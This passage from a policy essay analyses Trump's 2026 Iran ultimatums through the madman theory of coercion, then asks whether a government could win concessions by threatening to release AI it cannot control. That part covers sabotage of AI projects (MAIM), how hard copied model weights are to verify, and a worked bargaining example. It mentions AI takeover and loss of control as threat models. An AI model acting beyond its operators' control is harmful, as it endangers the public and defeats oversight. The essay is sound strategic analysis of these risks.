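Iran responded with brinkmanship in Schelling's sense by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Azizi and van Veen explain that Iran could do this without stopping every ship, by creating enough danger to raise insurance prices and make shipping companies reconsider the voyage. Higher energy prices then put pressure on Trump at home.

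On March 21 Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants, starting with the biggest, if it did not fully open the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. An Iranian representative answered that the strait was already "open to everyone" except Iran's enemies, according to Fox News' *A timeline of Trump’s escalating deadlines on Iran*. Two days later Trump cited "productive conversations" and gave Iran five more days. On March 26 he moved the deadline to April 6, as Gambrell and Rising (2026) reported in *Trump extends his deadline for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz*.

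His language became harsher as that date approached. On April 4 he warned that "all Hell" would descend on Iran in 48 hours, and on Easter Sunday he repeated the threat with obscenities. He then moved the deadline from Monday to Tuesday, April 7. By that morning the pattern was familiar enough for the Associated Press to publish Bedayn's *3 times Trump has given Iran deadlines and then delayed them* (2026).

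### April 7

Trump set the new deadline for 8 p.m. in Washington. That morning he wrote, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again." According to Stallard's *How Trump's ultimatum unravelled*, a reporter asked the White House whether Trump was considering a nuclear attack, and the press office replied that only the president knew "where things stand and what he will do". Nixon had wanted his aides to let slip almost exactly this about him, but Trump's staff said it on the record.

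Just under four hours before the deadline, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly asked Trump for two more weeks and asked Iran to let ships through in the meantime. Ninety minutes before the deadline, Trump agreed to suspend the attack for two weeks if Iran opened the strait completely and at once. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then promised "safe passage" in coordination with Iran's armed forces. This did not match Trump's condition, because Iran would still decide who could pass.

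The ceasefire was in trouble within hours. Israel said it did not cover Lebanon and bombed Beirut heavily, and Iran kept most tankers out of the strait. Talks in Islamabad on April 11 and 12 produced no agreement. Azizi and van Veen report that Iran seemed willing to accept a verified five-year freeze on uranium enrichment and to dilute its most enriched uranium at home. The United States wanted a twenty-year freeze and wanted Iran to hand over the uranium.

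On April 14 the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. Four days later it tightened the blockade, and Iran closed the strait completely. Trump told Bloomberg on April 20 that he expected the ceasefire to expire that Wednesday. According to Good Morning America's *Iran war* (2026), he extended the ceasefire indefinitely the next day but kept the blockade.

### The June agreement and its collapse

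On June 11 Trump announced that the United States would hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT" and would soon seize Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal. He cancelled the strikes five hours later, citing progress in negotiations, as Gulf News' *Trump's shifting Iran war rhetoric, in his own words* recounts. Later that month the two governments reached an interim agreement to stop fighting and negotiate, and Trump signed it at Versailles.

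The agreement gave the United States and Iran 60 days to end the war permanently and settle the nuclear dispute. During that time, Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. The New Indian Express' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that the text also gave Iran a vaguely defined role in managing traffic and left open whether it could charge fees after the 60 days. Iran used that clause to claim control of the waterway. A week after the signing, it began firing on ships using a route along Oman's coast that the US military oversaw and intended as a way around Iranian control. American forces struck back, and Iran attacked Arab countries.

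By July 12 Trump had declared the ceasefire over, though talks continued with Omani mediation. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that Washington wanted Iran to promise publicly not to attack ships and to open the strait without tolls. On July 23, after Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal, Trump said he was considering a "massive attack" that would be "bigger than ever before". *Trump Weighs 'Massive Attack' as Iran Rejects Cease-Fire Proposal* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Iran had not "received enough pain yet". On August 1 he held off, saying that Iran and other countries had asked him to and had agreed on the outline of a deal. Iranian state media denied that Iran had asked for anything.

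That month, the administration appeared ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Tehran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). The 60-day deadline passed on August 17 with the two sides further apart than in June. The same day, a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran's policy had become "fully offensive" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). By August 28, Trump had rejected a return to the strait deal and turned to economic pressure.

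### Autumn offers and the position in December

Two days after Trump addressed the United Nations on September 22, American and Iranian negotiators in New York were exploring a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Iran's plan would have reopened the strait within seven days if Washington ended the war on all fronts, released frozen Iranian assets, and lifted oil sanctions and the blockade. Trump rejected Iran's proposal, but mediators kept working, as Bull (2026) reported in *Negotiations continue after US rejects Iran's latest proposal*.

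In early November, just before the American midterm elections, Iran offered to carry out the plan in two days. Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* describes a letter from Vice President JD Vance to Iran's security chief about possible talks. Iran's first vice president called the American messages "an acknowledgement of our victory". Trump had recently told a rally that the United States would at some point have to give Iran "the hammer", but he now said a deal could happen.

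On November 9, International Business Times' *Iran reportedly offers to stop attacks on Gulf vessels* (2026) described a possible Iranian concession. Under the proposal, Iran would stop attacking Gulf states' ships in return for billions of dollars frozen in Qatar, and it appeared to drop its demand to control the strait.

No agreement had followed by early December. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), which carries CBS News reporting, quotes Trump as saying on December 1, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." Iranian officials replied that they had specific plans to break the blockade, and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would. On December 4 Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. By then the US military had turned back at least 163 vessels under the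 blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait. Trump was relying on the blockade to wear Iran down, though he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

### What each side gave up

The table compares the terms before and after Trump's main threats. The positions listed before the June threat are those from the April talks.

| Threat | American terms before | American terms after | Iranian terms before | Iranian terms after |
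|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21: destroy power plants | Surrender; end of nuclear and missile programmes | Open strait; deadline moved to April 6 | Passage restricted | Passage restricted; full opening only for a permanent peace, sanctions relief and reparations |
| April 7: "a whole civilization will die" | Open strait; Iran's ten-point proposal "not good enough" | Two-week truce; the same proposal "workable" | Full opening only for a permanent peace, sanctions relief and reparations | Two-week truce and supervised passage without those guarantees |
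| June 11: heavy strikes, seize Kharg Island | Twenty-year enrichment freeze; uranium removed; blockade | Nuclear terms postponed; blockade to end | Five-year freeze; uranium diluted at home; strait closed | Nuclear terms postponed; strait to reopen with a role for Iran |
| July 23: "massive attack" | Free passage, no tolls, public pledge of no attacks | Attack held off; apparent readiness to accept Iranian and Omani management, then a return to economic pressure | Claim to control the strait | Same claim |
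| Autumn: "the hammer" | September plan rejected | New contacts, then no agreement needed | Reopen in seven days if demands met | Reopen in two days if demands met; reported smaller offer; then seven fixed conditions |

Iran made its clearest concession on April 7. After insisting for weeks that it would not open the strait without a permanent end to the war, it accepted a two-week pause with no such promise. Trump also gave ground that day, accepting as a basis for talks the same Iranian proposal he had called "not good enough" on April 6. In it, Iran demanded that the United States withdraw all its forces from the region, end sanctions, pay for war damage and give Iran permanent control of the strait. Trump agreed only to discuss these demands, but that was still a long way from demanding surrender.

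In June both sides made promises, and the agreement offered Iran a role in the strait it had not had before the war. The July threat produced no visible Iranian concession. In November Iran's two-day offer sped up the reopening without changing what Iran wanted in return, so the reported offer to give up control of the strait was more substantial. But the blockade had been restricting Iran's oil exports for months by then, and that explains Iran's request for frozen money better than a vague remark about a hammer does.

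### The case that the April threat worked

Iran had let repeated American deadlines pass without opening the strait, then accepted a pause within hours of the most extreme threat of the war. Azizi and van Veen consider the April 7 post a tacit threat to use nuclear weapons and write that it "helps explain why Iran accepted the ceasefire in the first place". They are otherwise very critical of the war, so they had no obvious wish to give Trump credit.

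Trump's reputation may also have made the threat more alarming than it would have been from another president. The forecaster Nate Silver, whom the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes in *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory*, argues that Trump probably benefits in some ways because people can plausibly think he is irrational. The journalist Garrett Graff estimated that there was about a three percent chance that Trump would at some point use a nuclear weapon against Iran.

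Under Ellsberg's arithmetic, even a three percent chance of a nuclear attack would justify letting some ships through for two weeks, provided that conceding removed the risk and that an attack would be more than about 33 times as bad for Iran as the concession. By April 7 the immediate demand had shrunk from surrender to letting ships through, which was small enough for this reasoning to apply. But the three percent figure was a guess by Graff, an American journalist, and nobody outside Tehran knows what number Iranian leaders would have given.

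David Sanger of The New York Times called the outcome a "down-to-the-wire tactical victory". He argued that Trump's escalating language had helped him find the way out he had been seeking for weeks, and that the ceasefire should get oil moving and calm the markets, at least for a time. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about 14 percent, to around 95 dollars a barrel. Sanger added that the ceasefire had settled none of the issues that led to the war.

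### The case that Washington gained nothing

Drezner asks what the administration won "beyond the cease-fire itself". Ships had passed freely through the strait before the war. Now Iran decided who could pass, and oil executives complained to the White House that Iran might charge tolls. Iran also wanted the bombing to stop. It estimated the damage at 270 billion dollars, and Azizi and van Veen report that about 1,700 Iranian civilians had died. A pause therefore partly benefited Iran, and Iran barely delivered the open strait it was supposed to provide in return.

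Azizi and van Veen's broader argument also supports this side. They think Iran held out long enough to impose mounting costs on the United States, which led Washington to threaten Iran with destruction and then agree to a ceasefire. On this account, the threat showed how badly Trump needed a way out, though it may still have frightened Iran into providing one. Silver was unsure whether Iran or Trump had backed down.

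The writer David Frum, whom Drezner quotes, argues that foreign leaders may well think Trump is detached from reality but also know that he will flinch. In Frum's words, Trump has "every quality of the madman except indifference to pain". Seitz and Talmadge found the same weakness in the tariff disputes, and by the evening of April 7 Iran had already seen Trump postpone the attack three times.

Iran's later behaviour is consistent with Frum's view. It closed the strait in April, fired on ships in June, rejected a ceasefire in July and threatened to break the blockade in December. But Iranian leaders may instead have believed Trump's threats and concluded that complying would not make them safer, since the United States had twice attacked during negotiations. The strategy would fail in either case, but a president who is not frightening enough needs the opposite remedy from one who is too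 dangerous to trust.

"Always chickens out" is also inaccurate for Iran. Trump bombed the nuclear sites in 2025, started the war in February and resumed strikes in the summer, but he repeatedly postponed or cancelled the largest attacks he had announced. Iranian leaders could reasonably have learned to expect bombing but discount his most apocalyptic threats.

Trump's threats also caused a backlash at home. The Republican senator Lisa Murkowski condemned the post of April 7 as an affront to American ideals, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former ally of Trump's in Congress, called for his removal under the 25th Amendment, which covers presidents who cannot do their job. Sanger wrote within hours of the ceasefire that resuming the war was not particularly viable for Trump politically, and that the Iranians knew it. The backlash Schwartz describes could therefore have weakened the next threat.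 Trump's party lost the midterms in November, but voters were also angry about fuel prices and the war itself, so the result cannot show how much his apparent madness hurt him. Drezner suggests that the madman theory may have helped him at home by letting supporters see a retreat as a clever bluff.

### What Iranian records could settle

The most useful document would be a record of how Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which handles defence and foreign policy, discussed the ceasefire on April 6 and 7. If Iran had already told Pakistan it would accept a two-week pause when Trump posted his threat on the morning of April 7, the post did not cause the concession. Pakistan's messages could also show this. If the council rejected a pause on April 6 and accepted one the next day, the timing would support Sanger's view.

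Even then, the reasons would matter. If Iranian leaders feared for their power plants, they were responding to ordinary military strength, since six weeks of bombing had shown that the United States could destroy the plants. Supporting the madman theory would require evidence that they feared Trump in particular, such as an intelligence assessment that he might use a nuclear weapon without weighing the consequences, or that no adviser could restrain him. An assessment that he was bluffing but that a pause would let Iran rearm would support Drezner and Frum.

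Iranian records from June onwards could explain Iran's later defiance. If an assessment from July predicted that Trump would cancel the "massive attack" because of oil prices, it would show that his retreats had weakened his threats. If it predicted that he would attack no matter what Iran conceded, it would show that Iran believed his threats but not his assurances.

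## Whether recklessness with AI could win concessions

Iran's leaders knew what American bombs could do but had to guess whether Trump would order the attacks he described. A government could also threaten a disaster that it could not control once it began, by letting others believe it would release dangerous AI unless it got its way. Dangerous AI here means a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and not reliably under its operators' control. Release could mean deploying the system, removing its safeguards to race ahead of rivals, or giving it authority over weapons or state institutions. For example, a government under sanctions might hint that if the sanctions continue, it will let its most capable system run its cyber forces without human approval.

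Threatening to release dangerous AI differs from building a device that acts automatically, such as the launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments. Once a leader has switched on such a device, the opponent's move sets it off. A leader who threatens to release dangerous AI still has to choose to do it after the target refuses, so the target has to judge the leader's state of mind, as in the original madman theory. The leader loses control only after releasing the AI, when nobody can be sure what it will do or whether it will stop when the dispute ends.

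When a leader threatens to release an unsafe AI system, the target could conclude that the leader has extreme preferences or is unpredictable. With AI, the leader could also be sane but wrongly think the system is safe. That leader's threat is easy to believe because the leader sees no harm in releasing the system, but for the same reason the leader may release it even after getting the concession.

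### The nearest events

There appears to be no public example of a government making this threat. Any judgement about how well it would work is therefore an inference from bargaining theory, nuclear history and arguments about AI rivalry.

The nearest event involved Dead Hand, a semi-automated Soviet nuclear launch system from the Cold War. In late July 2025, Trump shortened the deadline he had given Putin to accept a ceasefire in Ukraine or face sanctions. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of Russia's security council, wrote that each new ultimatum was a step towards war, and Trump told him to "watch his words". DW (2025) reported that Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous "the fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be.

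On August 1 Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia*, 2025). The navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped*, 2025). In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) thought the signal was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion, though it was unclear what the order entailed. The Kremlin played it down, with its spokesman saying on August 4 that American submarines were always on alert anyway and that everyone should be "very, very cautious with nuclear rhetoric" (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). Trump was still threatening sanctions that day.

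Medvedev's allusion to Dead Hand drew a counter-threat and won no visible concession. The episode is weak evidence about AI, because many observers regarded him as a provocateur and because Dead Hand is meant to retaliate for an attack, not to force concessions by threatening disaster.

In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the United States and China to slow AI development together, Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The Chinese foreign ministry called the American warnings "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Trump sounded careless about the danger, but this was not coercion, because he demanded nothing from China in return for being more careful.

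At their summit later that month, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel commits both countries equally, and nothing suggests that Xi gave anything up for it, though an admirer of the madman theory could argue that Trump's attitude made Xi keener to talk.

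### Why the threat might work

A threat to release AI is easier to believe than a threat to launch a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, because releasing AI could bring the threatener large gains if the system worked. Some people favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every intellectual task. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), they assume that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else.

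On that view a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so a government that accepts this ranking could threaten to race without seeming mad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which is still better than the 0 a country gets if it alone holds back.

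With the same numbers, the assurance is worthless, because a government that prefers racing even when its rival holds back will race whether or not the rival meets its demand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a mutual race would be the worst outcome for both sides, like a crash in a game of chicken, and a threat to race would again be credible only if the leader making it seemed somewhat mad. The prospect of gain therefore makes threats to race credible mainly for leaders whose promises of restraint nobody should believe.

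A government that is losing a war has a different reason to release AI. Suppose it counts certain defeat as a loss of 80 and an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100. If releasing AI has a 50% chance of saving it and otherwise causes the catastrophe, its expected loss is 50, so gambling is better than accepting defeat. If it threatens to release AI, its opponent can be fairly sure that stopping the advance will prevent the release, because the government would no longer have this reason to gamble.

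Falling behind in the AI race could make a country similarly desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. A government in that position may have no dangerous AI to release, though it might steal some.

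The harm could also spread far beyond the country that caused it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI could kill at least 100 million people, including a takeover by systems with their own goals and a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". A weak country might therefore frighten a distant and much stronger one without having a missile that could reach it. But it would also frighten its own allies, who could join the effort to stop it.

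A threat to be reckless with AI works only if people fear the result, and some of that fear already exists. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. Someone making such a threat would therefore have less to explain than a few years ago. But the threat has to frighten the people who decide, and both leaders at that summit had dismissed calls for a slowdown.

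### Why a target might refuse

A target will fear a loss of control only if it believes that the AI is very capable and unreliable, and that the threatener would release it anyway. A target that thinks the AI is useless has nothing to fear from its release. One that thinks the AI is powerful and obedient will fear domination by the threatener, which is a reason to compete or attack.

Governments may also suspect a trick. Forlini found that many in China saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve an American lead. A threat based on the same danger would invite the same suspicion, especially if the demand were that China hold back its own AI.

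Ordinary competition also makes it harder to win concessions by threatening to drop safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that AI companies were weakening their safeguards in the race to be first. Anthropic, long seen as the most cautious of the leading companies, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes what it describes as a widespread belief among policymakers that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. These pressures make a threat to drop safeguards easy to believe, but the target may expect the threatener to drop them regardless of any concession, and so have little reason to make one.

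Even a sincere promise to shelve a system would be hard to check. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with access to them can copy them. A government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that other governments could steal the weights, since AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels of security, of which only the fifth would stop the most determined state attackers. The threatening government might therefore keep its promise and still be unable to stop someone else from releasing the system.

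Monitoring hardware is a partial remedy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments focused on advanced chips and prepared the methods in advance. Inspectors could then confirm that a large data centre was idle, much as cameras confirmed that North Korea's reactor had shut down. They still could not rule out that a finished model was running elsewhere.

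### Sabotage instead of concession

A frightened target may decide to destroy the AI project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a theory of such attacks with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate even after a first strike.

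MAIM depends on attacking early instead of retaliating. The theory is that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Other powers would disrupt the rival's project first, starting with covert sabotage and then, if necessary, using open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If every power expects this, each has less reason to seek dominance. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry at that point, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

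They also think the projects are easy to attack. Data centres are large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and only a few suppliers make the best chips. If this is right, a leader who cultivates a reputation for recklessness with AI gives rivals a reason to attack and has little protection. Schelling's householder and burglar were in a similar position, but here a rival could have reason to attack without fearing an immediate attack itself, if it expected the AI to soon become uncontrollable or too powerful to resist.

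David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would achieve so much. In *Refining MAIM*, which he wrote as an individual researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he points out that developers can restart a training run from a version saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games he took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them. He concludes that delay is too weak a punishment for a government that thinks its survival depends on finishing first, and that threatening something worse would risk a wider war.

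Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile strike would stop work at a particular data centre almost at once. That is compatible with Abecassis's view, because the programme could continue elsewhere.

Attackers would also have trouble knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres may reveal little about a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A government might mistake a new cloud computing service for an attempt at dominance and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

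Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their theory. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they propose inspections and agreed warnings to reduce mistakes. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line, since American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Abecassis finds the inspection proposal circular, because a government would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but could not make that threat effectively until it could see what its rival was doing.

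A group at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses about as much by stopping an AI project voluntarily as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a reckless project slower and more expensive, and might steer it towards safer methods.

If MAIM's supporters are right that sabotage is a workable option, a threatener can expect an attack instead of a concession. The target has more reason to bargain if the critics are right that sabotage would work poorly. But the critics doubt sabotage mainly because governments cannot see each other's progress, and a target that cannot see progress also cannot tell whether the threatener has kept a promise to stop.

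Some analysts propose alternatives to both sabotage and concession. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand any consequences of advanced AI, in part by developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country that could withstand the consequences of a release would have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

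### A worked example

Country A has a powerful AI system that it cannot reliably control. A tells Country B that it will give the system command of A's cyber forces unless B lifts its trade sanctions. B would lose 5 by lifting the sanctions and 100 in a catastrophe, whatever else it had lost by then.

In the earlier examples, p and q were the chances of an attack after refusal and after compliance. Here they are the chances of a catastrophe, which requires two things to happen. A has to release the system, and the release has to go badly. Suppose B thinks that A is 60 percent likely to release the system if B refuses, and that a release has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Then p is 0.12. With these losses, the condition for B to concede is

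p > 0.05 + 0.95q

B can also sabotage the system. Suppose that this costs B 3 in reprisals.

| What B does | Chance that A releases the AI | Chance of catastrophe | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60% | 12% | 12.0 |
| Concedes, and A has little other reason to release | 10% | 2% | 6.9 |
| Concedes, but A wants the gains from release anyway | 50% | 10% | 14.5 |
| Sabotages successfully | 15% | 3% | 5.9 |
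| Sabotages but mostly causes delay | 40% | 8% | 10.8 |

B lifts the sanctions if it trusts A to hold back afterwards and expects sabotage to do little. It refuses if A seems to want the system's benefits regardless, because conceding is a loss of 5 for B and is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of release from 60 percent to below about 37 percent. If sabotage would work well, B prefers it even to a deal it trusts A to keep. B would prefer the deal if reprisals did it 10 in harm instead of 3, so a threatener with nuclear weapons is in a better position than one without them.

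B's opinion of the technology matters as much as its opinion of A's leader. If B thought a release had only a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, it would lose 3 by refusing and about 5.5 by conceding, even if it trusted A. B would therefore refuse even if A looked completely mad. The figures are invented, and real governments would disagree widely about the 20 percent.

### How AI threats differ from nuclear threats

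| | Nuclear threat | AI threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain from carrying it out | Usually little or none | Possibly great military and economic power |
| Agreement about the harm | Strong since Hiroshima | Weak |
| Who could carry it out | Governments | Governments, and companies they may not fully control |
| Timing | A launch takes minutes | Release may be gradual, with no clear starting point |
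| Checking a promise to stop | Inspectors can monitor reactors and nuclear material | Chips are traceable, but copied weights are very hard to find |
| Protection against a first strike | Hidden submarines and dispersed missiles | Large, exposed data centres, though copies of a model may survive |

Several of these differences favour the target. Private companies build most advanced AI, as Hatz notes, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. A company may refuse to cooperate with a president who threatens to remove safeguards, which weakens the threat. The president may also be unable to stop a company from going ahead, which weakens any promise of restraint. A government with close control over its AI companies would have an advantage on both counts.

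The lack of a clear moment of release is a problem for compellence, which needs a deadline and a visible limit. Abecassis compares the gradual automation of AI research to "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response. A threatener could likewise remove safeguards one at a time, and the target might never see a point at which it had to give in.

Gradual change is more useful for brinkmanship. A government could raise the risk by giving a poorly controlled system more authority each week that a crisis lasted, while offering to withdraw that authority when the crisis ended. This works only if the government can withdraw the authority. If it has let outsiders copy the weights, it cannot recall them, so the target could no longer remove that risk by conceding. Hatz's review finds no close nuclear parallel for this kind of spread.

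A nuclear power can usually threaten another knowing that some of its own weapons would survive an attack. It can be less sure that an AI project would survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such a project could also endanger the nuclear balance, because AI might help a country locate an opponent's missiles and submarines or attack its command systems. An opponent that feared this might keep its weapons ready to launch at shorter notice. Putting dangerous AI in charge of military forces could therefore frighten a nuclear-armed target into preparing to launch instead of making concessions.

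Hatz also draws a lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Anyone threatening to be reckless with AI would meet similar resistance if they demanded that a rival stop but kept their own lead.

### When the strategy would pay

For recklessness with AI to win concessions, the target would have to fear a loss of control over the AI, and the demand would have to be small compared with the possible catastrophe. The concession would also have to remove the threatener's reason for releasing the system. A ceasefire could satisfy a government trying to avoid defeat, but a government that wants to dominate the world through AI would have no reason to stop. A demand for advanced chips would be a poor choice, since meeting it would make the threatener's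 next system more dangerous.

Two further requirements conflict. The target must be able to check that the threatener has stopped, but must also be unable or afraid to destroy the project. Keeping the AI in a few large data centres makes both inspection and sabotage easier. Spreading it across many small sites, or copying it abroad, protects it from attack but makes any promise to shut it down almost impossible to verify.

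A nuclear-armed state could partly escape this conflict, because rivals might see its data centres but not dare to bomb them. The most plausible user of the strategy is therefore a nuclear power that is losing a war, controls its AI companies closely and asks only for the fighting to stop. Such a state could already threaten to use nuclear weapons, so AI would add leverage only if its opponent found a gamble on AI that might save the state more believable than a missile launch that would certainly bring retaliation.

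## How a reputation for recklessness could lead to actual release

A leader who only pretends to be reckless with AI doesn't plan to release it, but the pretence can still lead to release because it affects what the leader has to do to be believed, how rivals prepare, and what officials think the leader wants. Nobody has documented this happening with dangerous AI, so we can only infer it from nuclear crises, incidents with existing AI systems, and simulations.

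### Steps that make the pose convincing

Verbal threats alone soon lose their effect, so a leader who wants to be believed has to do something a cautious government would not, such as cutting safety tests, removing a limit on what a system may do without approval, or letting junior officers activate it. Such steps are a form of brinkmanship because they raise the chance of disaster even if the leader does not intend to go further.

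Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, which created a risk that an officer would launch without approval, though none did. This is evidence that governments will accept such risks, but not that they do so to look reckless, because the main purpose was to make sure the United States could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A bluffing leader might avoid the risk by only pretending to take reckless steps. For example, a government could announce that it had stopped testing an AI system and carry on testing in secret.

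Governments may also loosen safeguards for reasons unrelated to threats. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), sent its senior officials and commanders an AI strategy. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his instruction to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. Hegseth also said the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

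Hegseth wanted speed and demanded nothing from a rival in return for more caution, so he was not posing as a madman. But a president who later wanted to look reckless would have fewer safeguards left to remove, and a rival would have trouble telling haste from a threat.

### The commitment trap

If the target refuses, the leader has to carry out the threat or show that it was empty. Scott Sagan called this problem the "commitment trap". *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000) examined American hints of a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack. Sagan argued that the hints are credible because a president whose warning had failed would feel compelled to retaliate, to protect a reputation for honouring commitments. The threat makes an attack less likely, but it makes a nuclear response more likely if the attack comes anyway.

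Suppose that without a threat, the chance of a chemical attack is 30 percent and the chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons is 5 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 1.5 percent. If a threat cuts the chance of attack to 10 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 4 percent, even though the threat prevents two-thirds of attacks. A threat to release AI could likewise make release more likely, even if most targets gave in to it.

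President Kennedy described this pressure during the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they were there, he told his advisers he should have said the United States didn't care. But because he had said it would not allow them, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. His warning pushed him into a confrontation, but he could still choose how far to go, and he chose a naval blockade.

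The Gulf War of 1991 illustrates a slower version of the trap. President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out using nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, but publicly left the question open. Iraq did not use chemical weapons, and Sagan concludes that nobody knows whether the American threats had any effect. Bush and his advisers later revealed in their memoirs that he had ruled out a nuclear response. Sagan expected that another vague hint would then look like another bluff, which would tempt future officials to make more explicit threats, and those are harder to abandon.

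The target of a nuclear threat can also come under pressure to use nuclear weapons if it answers with a threat of its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* considers what would have happened if President Joe Biden had answered Putin's threats over Ukraine this way. If Putin had then used a nuclear weapon, Biden would have had to respond in kind or lose credibility.

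However, leaders often escape the trap. Nixon let his 1969 deadline pass, and Putin has not used nuclear weapons even though Western governments sent Ukraine weapons he had warned them not to send. But opponents will then doubt the leader's next threat unless the leader takes a more dangerous step to support it.

### Accidents during an alert

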